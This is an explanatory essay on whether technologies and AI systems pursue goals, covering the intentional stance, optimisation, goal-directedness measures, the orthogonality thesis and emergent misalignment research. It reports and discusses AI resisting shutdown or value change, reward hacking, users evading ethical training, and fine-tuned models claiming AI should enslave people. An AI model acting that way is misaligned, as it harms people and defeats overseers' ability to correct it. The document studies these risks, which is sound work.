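# Whether Advanced Technologies Can Act on Their Own Timescales and Without Regard for Human Interests

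## What it means for a technology to pursue a goal

Some technologies keep acting after their builders stop paying attention, and some act faster than anyone can follow. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without further instructions. Trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann described how a machine could build a copy of itself. Companies now sell AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some philosophers, engineers and AI researchers worry that such technologies could behave as if they were pursuing goals without regard for people, and do so too fast or over too long a time for people to correct them.

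Three arguments support the worry. The argument from indifference holds that a capable system whose goal gives people no weight will harm them as a side effect, by using or displacing things they need. The argument from timescale mismatch holds that a process can do damage before people understand it, or continue doing damage after they stop watching. The argument from optimisation pressure starts from the fact that people can seldom measure what they want, so they optimise a measurable substitute, or proxy. It holds that the harder a search, training or selection process optimises the proxy, the more it sacrifices whatever the proxy leaves out. These arguments depend heavily on what "goal" means, and people use the word in at least three ways when they talk about machines.

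### Three senses of the word

A windscreen wiper has a goal in the sense that its maker had one for it. The heart has no maker, yet people say just as readily that it is there to pump blood. On the etiological view, which *Function and Teleology* sets out, a thing's capacity to do something explains why the thing is there in both cases. The manufacturer put the wiper on the car because it can clear water from the glass. Natural selection explains the heart, because animals whose hearts pumped blood left descendants that have hearts too.

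Biologists have long been uneasy about describing biological traits in terms of goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists the reasons Ernst Mayr identified, including that such descriptions seem to let a future outcome cause a present trait and that they attribute minds to things without them. Natural selection avoids both problems because it explains today's hearts by the blood that earlier hearts pumped, without assuming that hearts intend anything.

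In the third sense, a goal is an aim represented inside the system. A route planner stores a destination, compares ways of getting there and picks one. If the usual road is closed, it finds another, whereas a windscreen wiper keeps sweeping dry glass until somebody turns it off. Represented aims matter most to the argument from indifference because a system that has them can find new ways to achieve them.

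A single system can have a different goal in each sense. The developers of a language model, an AI system that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text, want a useful assistant. Training keeps whichever internal settings lower the model's error. Neither fact settles whether the finished model represents any aim of its own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) mentions "reduce training loss" (that is, reduce the error) as the obvious candidate for such an aim, but treats it as too abstract to be expected to work as a psychological drive.

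### The intentional stance

We can avoid the difficulty of looking inside a thing by asking only what helps to predict its behaviour, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies. In the physical stance, we predict from a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we ignore the material and assume that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants based on what it believes.

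The strategy works on people, most animals and some artefacts. A chess player who supposes that the computer "wants" to keep its rook can predict that it will not take a knight if doing so would later lose the rook. Dennett even reports an electrician who explained how to protect a pump from lightning by saying that lightning always wants the best way to ground.

Describing something in terms of goals is useful only if it lets us predict something we could not predict before. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which one could describe as a rational agent whose only desire is to stay where it is. The description fits perfectly but is worthless, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put.

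That answer seems to make goals depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, and who would see people as engineers see thermostats. Dennett replied that such Martians would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements and sounds, and the market will respond the same way to all of them. Only an observer who recognizes them as orders sees that pattern. An observer may choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective matter.

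*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a stricter test, called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical or mechanical account covers all and only those actions, but "it wants food" unites them. One mechanism explains everything a simple thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. Dennett goes some of the way towards this test. He imagines giving a thermostat eyes to spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. He argues that as the connections multiply, it becomes harder to read the device's internal states as being about anything but heat and that room.

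### Optimising systems

*The ground of optimization*, an essay by Alex Flint, defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. The definition makes no reference to minds. Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by correcting a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it, and with enough time the program reaches the same answer, to the last digit. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed its data in this way.

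A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a satellite does not, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap is a harder case. Daniel Filan had raised it against earlier definitions because the cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, which is a small set of places compared with everywhere they might go. Flint excludes it because the water started inside, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

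Systems can satisfy the definition more or less strongly. A barrier that would stop a rolling ball no longer does if a robot in the valley has the task of getting the ball to the bottom. Flint calls this ability to overcome obstacles robustness and adds two further measures. Duality is the extent to which one can separate the part of a system that optimises from the part being optimised. The robot is easy to separate from the ball, but a tree, which can regrow after being felled at the base, has no such division. Retargetability is how small a change would send the system to a different target. Changing one sign in the robot's code may make it push the ball to the hilltop just as persistently, while no change that small would redirect a ball that is merely rolling.

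Because the definition requires no planner, it can cover processes spread across many machines and people. It also covers many things that nobody would call agents, such as bacteria spreading through a population and, arguably, self-reinforcing warming. Unlike an agent in the ordinary sense, these cannot learn to steer towards an outcome in unfamiliar surroundings.

### A number for goal-directedness

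MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the amount by which one predicts a system's behaviour better by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by supposing that it acts at random. For one decision among n options it comes to this:

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The goal is written as a utility function, and each action is predicted with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action), where β sets how strongly the prediction favors actions with higher expected utility. MEG is the average log probability this prediction gives to the actions the system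 takes, minus log(1/n), the log probability of guessing uniformly among n available actions, with β chosen to make the difference as large as possible. A score of zero means that assuming the goal predicts the system's actions no better than random guessing.

The utility expresses the goal being tested, and the number β measures how closely behaviour follows that goal. When β is zero, the model's choices are random, and as β grows, they converge on the option with the highest utility. For any given expected utility, this family of models includes the most random behaviour that achieves it, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal.

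The running example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model gives its moves an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Scores add up over several decisions. A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is no more accidental than that of a mouse that always finds it.

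MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on simulated agents in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal region, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent aimed for it. They acknowledge two serious limits. The measure may be intractable to calculate in large, realistic settings. The result also depends heavily on which variables the investigator picks, and any deterministic system scores the maximum for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does.

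Critics have built a wider objection on that second limit. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that the mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and that it might want the cheese now or be content with it tomorrow. No general procedure separates these possibilities, and they conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further. They argue that nobody can check any of four conditions for agency (having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to inputs) without first making an arbitrary choice, which they call a reference frame. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that temperature as its goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing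 Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and could not be an objective feature of anything.

The dispute is smaller than it looks, because an observer using MEG chooses which goal to test but has no say in the score for that goal. Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and a thermostat switches the heating on or off. If the goal tested is a comfortable temperature, a working thermostat scores 0.69 per decision, and one jammed in the "on" position scores zero because it is right only half the time. If the goal tested is "heater on", the jammed thermostat scores 0.69 and the working one scores zero.

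### A thermostat, a worm, a market and a language-model agent

A thermostat passes Flint's test because it returns the room to the set temperature after someone opens a window, and turning the dial changes its target. It also does well on MEG. It barely qualifies as goal-directed under the intentional stance, because anyone who knows how the switch works can predict everything it will do. It does not represent a plan, and the only goals involved are those of its maker and owner.

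The tests differ more sharply on a computer worm. The Slammer worm of 2003 sent copies of itself to addresses it picked more or less at random. An infected network is an optimising system in Flint's sense because, from almost any first infection, it moves towards the state in which every vulnerable machine carries the worm. If someone cleans a machine without repairing the flaw, it will soon be infected again. Under MEG, whether the worm "has a goal" depends on which variable counts as the decision. If the goal is the number of infections and the decision is the choice of address, the worm scores zero because it chooses at random. If the decision is whether to send copies at all, it gets the maximum score. Flint's description is more useful to the people whose machines are infected, because it makes clear that removing copies will not be enough.

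In a market of trading programs, it is hard to know what to test. Each program has an objective that a firm gave it. The market as a whole was given none, but if the same share trades at different prices on two exchanges, buying and selling will close the gap, and will close it again after a disturbance. The market is then an optimising system like the tree, in which no part optimises on behalf of the rest. In a sudden crash, however, programs sell because other programs are selling, and where prices end up may depend on small accidents along the way, as with billiard balls, Flint's example of a system that optimises nothing. The intentional stance gives only rough predictions here. Dennett concedes that it cannot predict a trader's exact purchases, though it may well predict that the trader will not buy utilities today.

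MEG mostly breaks down when agents' decisions depend on each other. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of two mice competing for one piece of cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, and the methods for resolving it require computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One can still score a single trading program by treating the others as part of its environment, but that ignores the interactions that make markets behave oddly. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest using simulations to study goal-directed behaviour as something that emerges among interacting agents.

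The fourth case is a language-model agent, a language model that can take actions, such as running programs or moving through a simulated world, and see the results. It is highly retargetable, since a new sentence of instructions may be enough to change what it works towards. The intentional stance comes naturally and is often useful, but it is harder to apply to a language model than to an animal. An observer can safely guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and infer its beliefs from there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that nobody has an equally safe guess about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so both its beliefs and its desires are unknown.

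Failure is also hard to interpret, because an agent may fall short of a goal through lack of ability. A measure that followed MEG accounts for this by estimating what a model can do and then measuring how much of that ability it uses on a task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), most models did not fully use their abilities even on modest tasks with blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both date from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the result is better evidence that a model can fail to use all its ability than of how today's agents behave.

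Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals in the third sense, inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move to a goal square through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. Its moves got worse as grids grew larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and finish, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through in every trial. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers conjecture that an association from training, perhaps from games in which keys mean progress, competed with the instructions. If so, the system's selected effect conflicted with its given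 purpose.

Arghal and colleagues then trained small separate networks, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. Using activity recorded before the model began to reason, a probe could locate the goal to within two squares on average. Using activity recorded after reasoning, a probe could identify the model's next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Probes could identify the next five moves together at most 7.3% of the time, using activity from before reasoning, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The activity therefore contains information about the goal and a rough short plan. It is less clear whether the model uses this information. When the researchers altered the activity in a single layer, the chosen moves did not change, and only changes across all layers at once had an effect. They leave open whether the information causes the model's moves, which it would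 have to do to count as a represented aim in the full sense. The evidence shows that the model has something more than a thermostat does, but only in a toy world and over a handful of steps.

### Technology as a whole

An older tradition describes technology in general as having goals. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a newspaper letter called "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were developing faster than any animal or plant had, that people were breeding them, and that people would eventually stand to machines as horses and dogs now stand to people. In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), he answered the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover needs a bee to reproduce, yet nobody says clover has no reproductive system.

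The French sociologist Jacques Ellul proposed a less fanciful mechanism for the idea in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean all the methods people have reasoned out for the sake of efficiency, in administration and advertising as much as in engineering. Once one method is measurably more efficient than its rivals, he held, people have no real choice but to adopt it, and every new method creates problems and opportunities that call for others. The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this whole tradition of thought in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He did not think machines had a will of their own, but he described how institutions come to adjust their ends to suit the means they already have, so that a large technical system gets what it needs to keep going whether or not anyone would have chosen that result.

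The reply is that people do choose which technologies to adopt. The historian David Noble studied the automation of American machine tools in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, manufacturers could either record a skilled machinist's movements and play them back, or have office staff program the machines. The second approach became standard, and Noble argued that this was due more to Air Force money and managers' wish to control the shop floor than to efficiency. Governments have also reversed the use of technologies that were cheap and worked well, as they did when they agreed in 1987 to phase down the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer.

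Flint's definition helps clarify the disagreement. If technology follows its own course, development that is blocked on one path should reach much the same place by another, whereas if institutions decide the course, changing who pays and who governs should produce lasting differences. The ozone agreement is evidence against the strong form of Ellul's claim. It is weaker evidence against Winner's, because Winner was concerned with systems on which a whole society has come to depend, while the ozone-depleting chemicals were made by a small number of firms and substitutes were within reach.

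### Whether catastrophe needs an agent

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the best-known recent case for danger from AI, rests on agency. It locates the danger in systems that have advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would bring. Such a system would have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective.

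But a single machine need not have all three properties, since it could supply the capability while people supply the plan and the understanding. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, only carried out its program, and the states behind it supplied all of the strategy. A far more capable system directed by equally determined people could do far more harm, and could exist sooner than a machine that plans for itself. People and machine together still have all three properties, but what could stop them depends on who or what does the planning. Laws, access controls and investigators can reach people, and a few people can direct only so many systems at once.

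Some disasters happen without anyone or anything planning them. An epidemic, for example, needs only a replicator, which is anything that copies itself using the materials or resources around it, such as a virus or a computer worm. Replicators are the most obvious source of runaway processes, in which growth feeds itself until people can no longer stop or reverse it without unacceptable losses. Whether a process gets that far depends on how fast it grows compared with how long people take to notice it, understand it and act. Something that doubles every hour grows about a thousandfold in ten hours. A town council that meets weekly would not yet have heard of it by then, but an automatic cut-off might have stopped it at the second doubling.

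A technology can cause a catastrophe without agency, but one with agency can also oppose efforts to stop it. Radioactive contamination can be lethal for centuries, but it does not hide from the people cleaning it up or change its behaviour when they find a method that works. A planning system with a reason to carry on might do both, and people would then have to anticipate its actions as well as repair the damage.

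### Indifference, hostility and neglect

A system is indifferent to people if it gives their welfare no weight when it selects an action. A hostile system counts harm to people in an action's favor. In cases of neglect, the system, or whoever runs it, gives people's welfare some weight but fails to act on it because of haste or lack of information. *Just Do It!?* (2025) uses the term "blind goal-directedness" for computer-using AI agents that keep pursuing an objective they should have questioned. From the outside, this behavior could be neglect or indifference. The difference shows when someone points out the harm, because that gives only a neglectful system a reason to stop.

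The thermostat and the worm are indifferent to people simply because nothing in them could represent a person. It is more disputed whether a system could understand human welfare perfectly well and still give it no weight. The orthogonality thesis implies that it could, since it claims that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

Behaviour in one setting may not show which attitude a system has. Suppose a program that chooses sites for dams floods a village every time, because the best valleys all have villages in them. Its record would fit the goal "destroy villages" as well as it fits "generate power", and it would score highly on MEG for either one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest that changed circumstances might separate true goals from those that coincide with them. In this case, the program could be offered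 two valleys that are equally good for power, one with a village and one empty. A hostile program would choose the valley with the village, one with even a little concern for people would choose the empty valley, and an indifferent one would have no reason to prefer either.

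## Whether intelligence brings concern for people

A program that chooses sites for dams may not know what a village is. A more intelligent system would know, but according to the orthogonality thesis, it would not necessarily care about the people who live there. Many people expect that it would care, because they suppose that a system able to master physics, economics and human psychology would also notice that drowning people is bad. If they are right, the argument from indifference applies only to fairly stupid machines, and the most capable ones will be the safest.

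### The thesis and three ways to read it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that a mind of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom says "almost any" in effect, because he allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

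People have understood the thesis in at least three ways. The most modest reading is that such minds are possible. Bostrom claims only this. He adds in a note that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) a particular goal, whether silly or respectful of people.

A stronger reading of the thesis is that such minds are no harder to build than others. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, and they would remember to eat and to do useful research along the way. On this reading, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as people who wanted the money. It would not need a blind spot that kept it from noticing that paperclips are pointless.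 The only difficulty is in achieving the goal itself, so the thesis does not cover goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

The third reading is that people are likely to build such minds. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advocates slide from the first reading to this one. The essay distinguishes a moderate version, in which there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will be unfriendly, from an extreme one, in which a system's intelligence tells us almost nothing about its goals. In the extreme version, a goal is like a random draw from an enormous range of goals, very few of which leave room for people, so disaster is close to certain. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely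 weak one. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers only about what is possible. Both samples were tiny, but they suggest that people use the term to mean different things.

The case for danger from AI includes three claims that need different support. The first is that developers cannot count on intelligence alone to make a system safe. This requires only the weak reading of the orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent mind could be indifferent to people. The second is that a system with a bad goal will neither lose that goal as it becomes more capable nor be less capable because of it. This requires the strong reading, because if such goals made systems less capable, the dangerous systems would also be the weak ones. The third is that the systems companies build will have such goals often enough to matter. This is a prediction about training methods and developers,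 and no argument about possible minds can establish it. Whether a system with such a goal would harm anyone is a separate question that depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful.

### Belief and desire

The usual argument for the thesis comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Greater intelligence gives a system better beliefs, including beliefs about what hurts people and what people call wrong. If Hume was right, those beliefs will not change what the system does unless they bear on something it already wants.

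Yudkowsky writes that a paperclip maximiser would need to work out how many paperclips each plan would produce and which plan would produce the most. These are questions of fact, which it can answer without asking what is good. It would not disagree with people about the value of human life, because it would never consider the question. *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It website accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, compares morality with humour. An alien could learn to predict exactly which jokes people will laugh at and still find nothing funny. Similarly, a machine could get full marks in an ethics exam but choose its actions by a different calculation.

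A further argument is that such a goal would last. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want people killed and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse a change that made it care about people, because it would judge the change by its current goal and the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

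Philosophers still disagree about Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also have a mind so alien that it contains nothing like human beliefs and desires. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that these are only possibilities. The objection is fair against anyone who uses them to show that uncaring machines are likely, but Bostrom's thesis requires only that such machines be possible. Hume's argument cannot show that they are likely either, because desires that do not come from intelligence must come from somewhere else, and training might supply decent ones.

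### Whether moral facts would move a machine

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are correct, a superintelligence might discover moral facts as it discovers mathematical ones, and then act on them. One argument for this starts from a man imagined in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, even though he will suffer on Tuesday as much as anyone would. Parfit called this Future-Tuesday Indifference and considered it irrational. If a preference can be irrational in itself, a fully rational mind would presumably drop it, and might also drop a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible.

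Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational without being unintelligent. He could be superb at planning, and would use that skill to move as much of his pain as possible to Tuesdays. Parfit's description supports this reply. The man knows that the pain will be just as bad on a Tuesday, that he is the one who will feel it, and that the days of the week are only a convention. He has no false beliefs, so learning more would not cure him. He may lack some kind of good sense, but he has the knowledge and planning ability that would make a machine powerful.

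The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines a more elaborate argument from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. The argument adds to realism the assumptions that a superintelligence could know the moral truths and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Philosophers call the second assumption moral internalism. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung points out, however, that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so we can't tell from these figures how many people hold both views.

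Dung's reply uses the example of the amoralist, a person, perhaps even a professor of ethics, who understands moral theory very well but is completely unmoved by it. Internalists do not usually deny that such people exist, but they say that an amoralist who calls something wrong is not making a genuine moral judgement. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that its statement was not a genuine moral judgement.

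An objection is reassuring only if it shows that a mind without moral motivation would be worse at something else. The American philosopher Peter Railton has suggested something close to this, partly on the evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He thinks that learning to respond to morally important features of a situation may be so closely connected to learning to respond to the world in general that it would be hard to remove the first ability without damaging the second. Dung answers that a system could have every moral ability and still not care. That answer preserves the thesis as Bostrom stated it, but Railton's suggestion was about how minds normally develop. If he is right, machines that learn as people do may tend to acquire some concern.

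### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual argument for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, is invalid because its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. They accept the first premise, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, if "intelligence" means skill at reaching given goals. They accept the second, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, if the word means the general kind of intelligence that people have.

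Müller and Cannon argue that keeping to one meaning of "intelligence" does not help the case that AI threatens people either. A generally intelligent being can reflect on its goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether the counting was worthwhile and give it up. A system with only instrumental skill may never leave the problem it was built for. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but threatened nobody, because it considered nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider its power supply, its opponents and its own survival. Müller and Cannon ask why a system able to do that would not also consider whether winning at Go matters.

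They illustrate the puzzle with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary successor to AlphaGo. The standard argument requires that it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no principled basis for allowing the first thought and ruling out the second.

Dung distinguishes being able to think something from having a reason to act on it. The program may be able to reconsider its goal, but it would judge any change by the goal it has now, and by that measure the change is a loss. This distinction clarifies Müller and Cannon's list of forbidden thoughts, which includes the thought that world domination may involve suffering, and the thought that stabbing a person hurts them and should therefore be avoided. Knowing that domination causes suffering and that stabbing hurts would help a machine predict how people will behave, and only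 the conclusion that stabbing should therefore be avoided requires more than knowledge.

People do sometimes change their deepest aims, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. He first suggests that humans' truly final goals are drives such as hunger, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers at least overrule theirs. His second suggestion, which is better, draws on reinforcement learning, in which developers write a rule that scores a system's behaviour and training strengthens whatever scores well. A system can become excellent at earning points under almost any scoring rule, even one that rewards a boat in a video game for going round in circles, so its skill has no bearing on what it is trying to do. Dung leaves open whether this holds for systems that can handle a wide range of real-world tasks. Perhaps only some kinds of reward can produce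 abilities that broad.

Whether a system would reconsider a harmful goal depends largely on how many values it has. When people reconsider a goal, they generally weigh it against other things they care about. A parent may let a child win at chess, for example, because the child's enjoyment matters more to the parent than winning. A system with a single final goal has nothing to weigh against it, but one with many values, some of them humane, might reason its way out of a bad plan as people do. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore applies more strongly to machines that have absorbed a mixture of human values than to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

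### Values as a guide to what matters

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that useful machines will be of the mixed kind, because intelligence without values would not work. No agent can consider every possible consequence of its actions. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. A machine writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Living things can limit what they consider because they have evolved tastes, pains and fears that direct their attention to the few things likely to matter. Heylighen says that language models can do so because they have learned what is relevant from human writing, and have absorbed human values along with it.

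Heylighen applies this to a language model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible. Even if the model knew how to make paperclips from living tissue, it would never propose using people, because nothing in human writing makes that a plausible next step. A machine that considered only the number of paperclips would lack this guidance and be overwhelmed by possibilities. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

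The example of chess suggests that intelligence needs less elaborate values than Heylighen claims. Chess programs play far better than any human without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they have learned to estimate which positions lead to a win and ignore most of the rest. They do need something to direct their attention, as he says, but an estimate of how much each move helps them win is enough, and it includes no concern for the opponent. A paperclip maximiser might learn to judge what is relevant to paperclips in the same way.

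Heylighen's claim about language models is harder to dismiss, because they do learn from people. He expects them to behave decently by default, since writers mostly condemn cruelty and fraud. This claim falls under the third reading, because it concerns what developers are likely to get when they train a model on such writing. He allows that users can sometimes get around a model's ethical training, and that reinforcement learning can produce systems that exploit loopholes in their scoring. People have also written a great deal from the point of view of cruel and dishonest characters, and a model trained on human writing learns to continue that kind of text as well.

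### Whether selection would wear a goal away

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, gives a different reason to doubt that a powerful mind would keep a trivial goal. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence does not bring kindness, but argues that such a goal would not survive while the system improved itself and competed with others. "Paperclip" is an everyday human concept, so the system would have to keep translating it into new terms as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to reject improvements to its own motives, while rivals pursued greater capability directly. The essay therefore predicts that the winners would value intelligence for its own sake, an idea it takes from the philosopher Nick Land.

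One answer is that a paperclip maximiser can pursue science and computing power as means to its goal, just as a person can study law without loving it. The essay replies that a motive that works for a while may still lose over a long competition. The crux, according to the essay, is the possibility that a system with a foolish goal might win once, early, and then prevent any rival from appearing. The essay argues that even this system would have to keep thinking hard to stay in control. However, that thinking would not necessarily change its goal.

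If keeping a goal is difficult, that counts against the strong reading. Yudkowsky accepts that the thesis would be in doubt if an agent had special difficulty continuing to pursue any goal other than kindness. But kindness looks no easier to keep. "Person" and "welfare" are also everyday human concepts, and a system that had to preserve them through every revolution in its understanding of physics would be at the same disadvantage against rivals that cared only about capability. The essay offers no assurance that people would be safe, since if its argument succeeds, a system could gradually lose its concern for people as well as its goal of making paperclips.

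### What training does to a model's values

Neither side can settle by reasoning alone what goals trained systems will tend to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* gives a simple reason for optimism. Almost all developers want their systems to be compatible with people, so if compatible systems are about as easy to build as any others, most systems will be compatible. *If Anyone Builds It* agrees that any training method makes some preferences easier to instil than others, but argues that current methods favour strange and unintended ones.

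Some of the best evidence was found by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues took GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. The examples included nothing about ethics or harming people. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were what they called misaligned. These included claims that AI should enslave people and dangerous advice for someone who was bored. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

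A comparison model learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had requested the code for a computer security class. This model showed almost none of the effect, so the code alone was not enough to change a model's other answers. The effect seems to have depended on the original examples portraying an assistant that would plant such code without telling anyone.

Other groups soon found the same effect with other training material. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Researchers at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found patterns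 of activity inside affected models that correspond to kinds of character. The pattern most closely tied to the change was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious people. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour reversed most of the misalignment.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that goals are random draws. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes a version of that idea from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He asks why, without a specific reason, anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible goals. If a model's values were independent of one another, teaching it to write insecure code would change nothing else about it. Instead, its values changed together, roughly as they do in people, since someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is more likely than most to be unpleasant in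 other ways. Models seem to learn these connections from human writing. The goals that training is likely to produce are therefore a small and familiar part of all possible goals, and the fact that most possible goals include no concern for people is little evidence that a trained model will lack it.

The same connections can also make a model's behavior worse. Training GPT-4o on six thousand examples, very few compared with its earlier training data, was enough to make some of its answers harmful, and nobody had to argue against its values or mention harming people. The altered model retained its knowledge of what people consider wrong, but that knowledge did not prevent the change. This supports Bostrom's claim that the same understanding can go with different aims, but only modestly, because the model was answering questions and most of its answers were still harmless. It may have been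 playing a role without having any lasting aim.

Many of the bad answers were also hostile, whereas a paperclip maximiser would be indifferent. The model probably learned this hostility from villains in its training text. Training on human writing may make an indifferent AI like Bostrom's sand-counter less likely, but it may also make human-like malice easier to produce.

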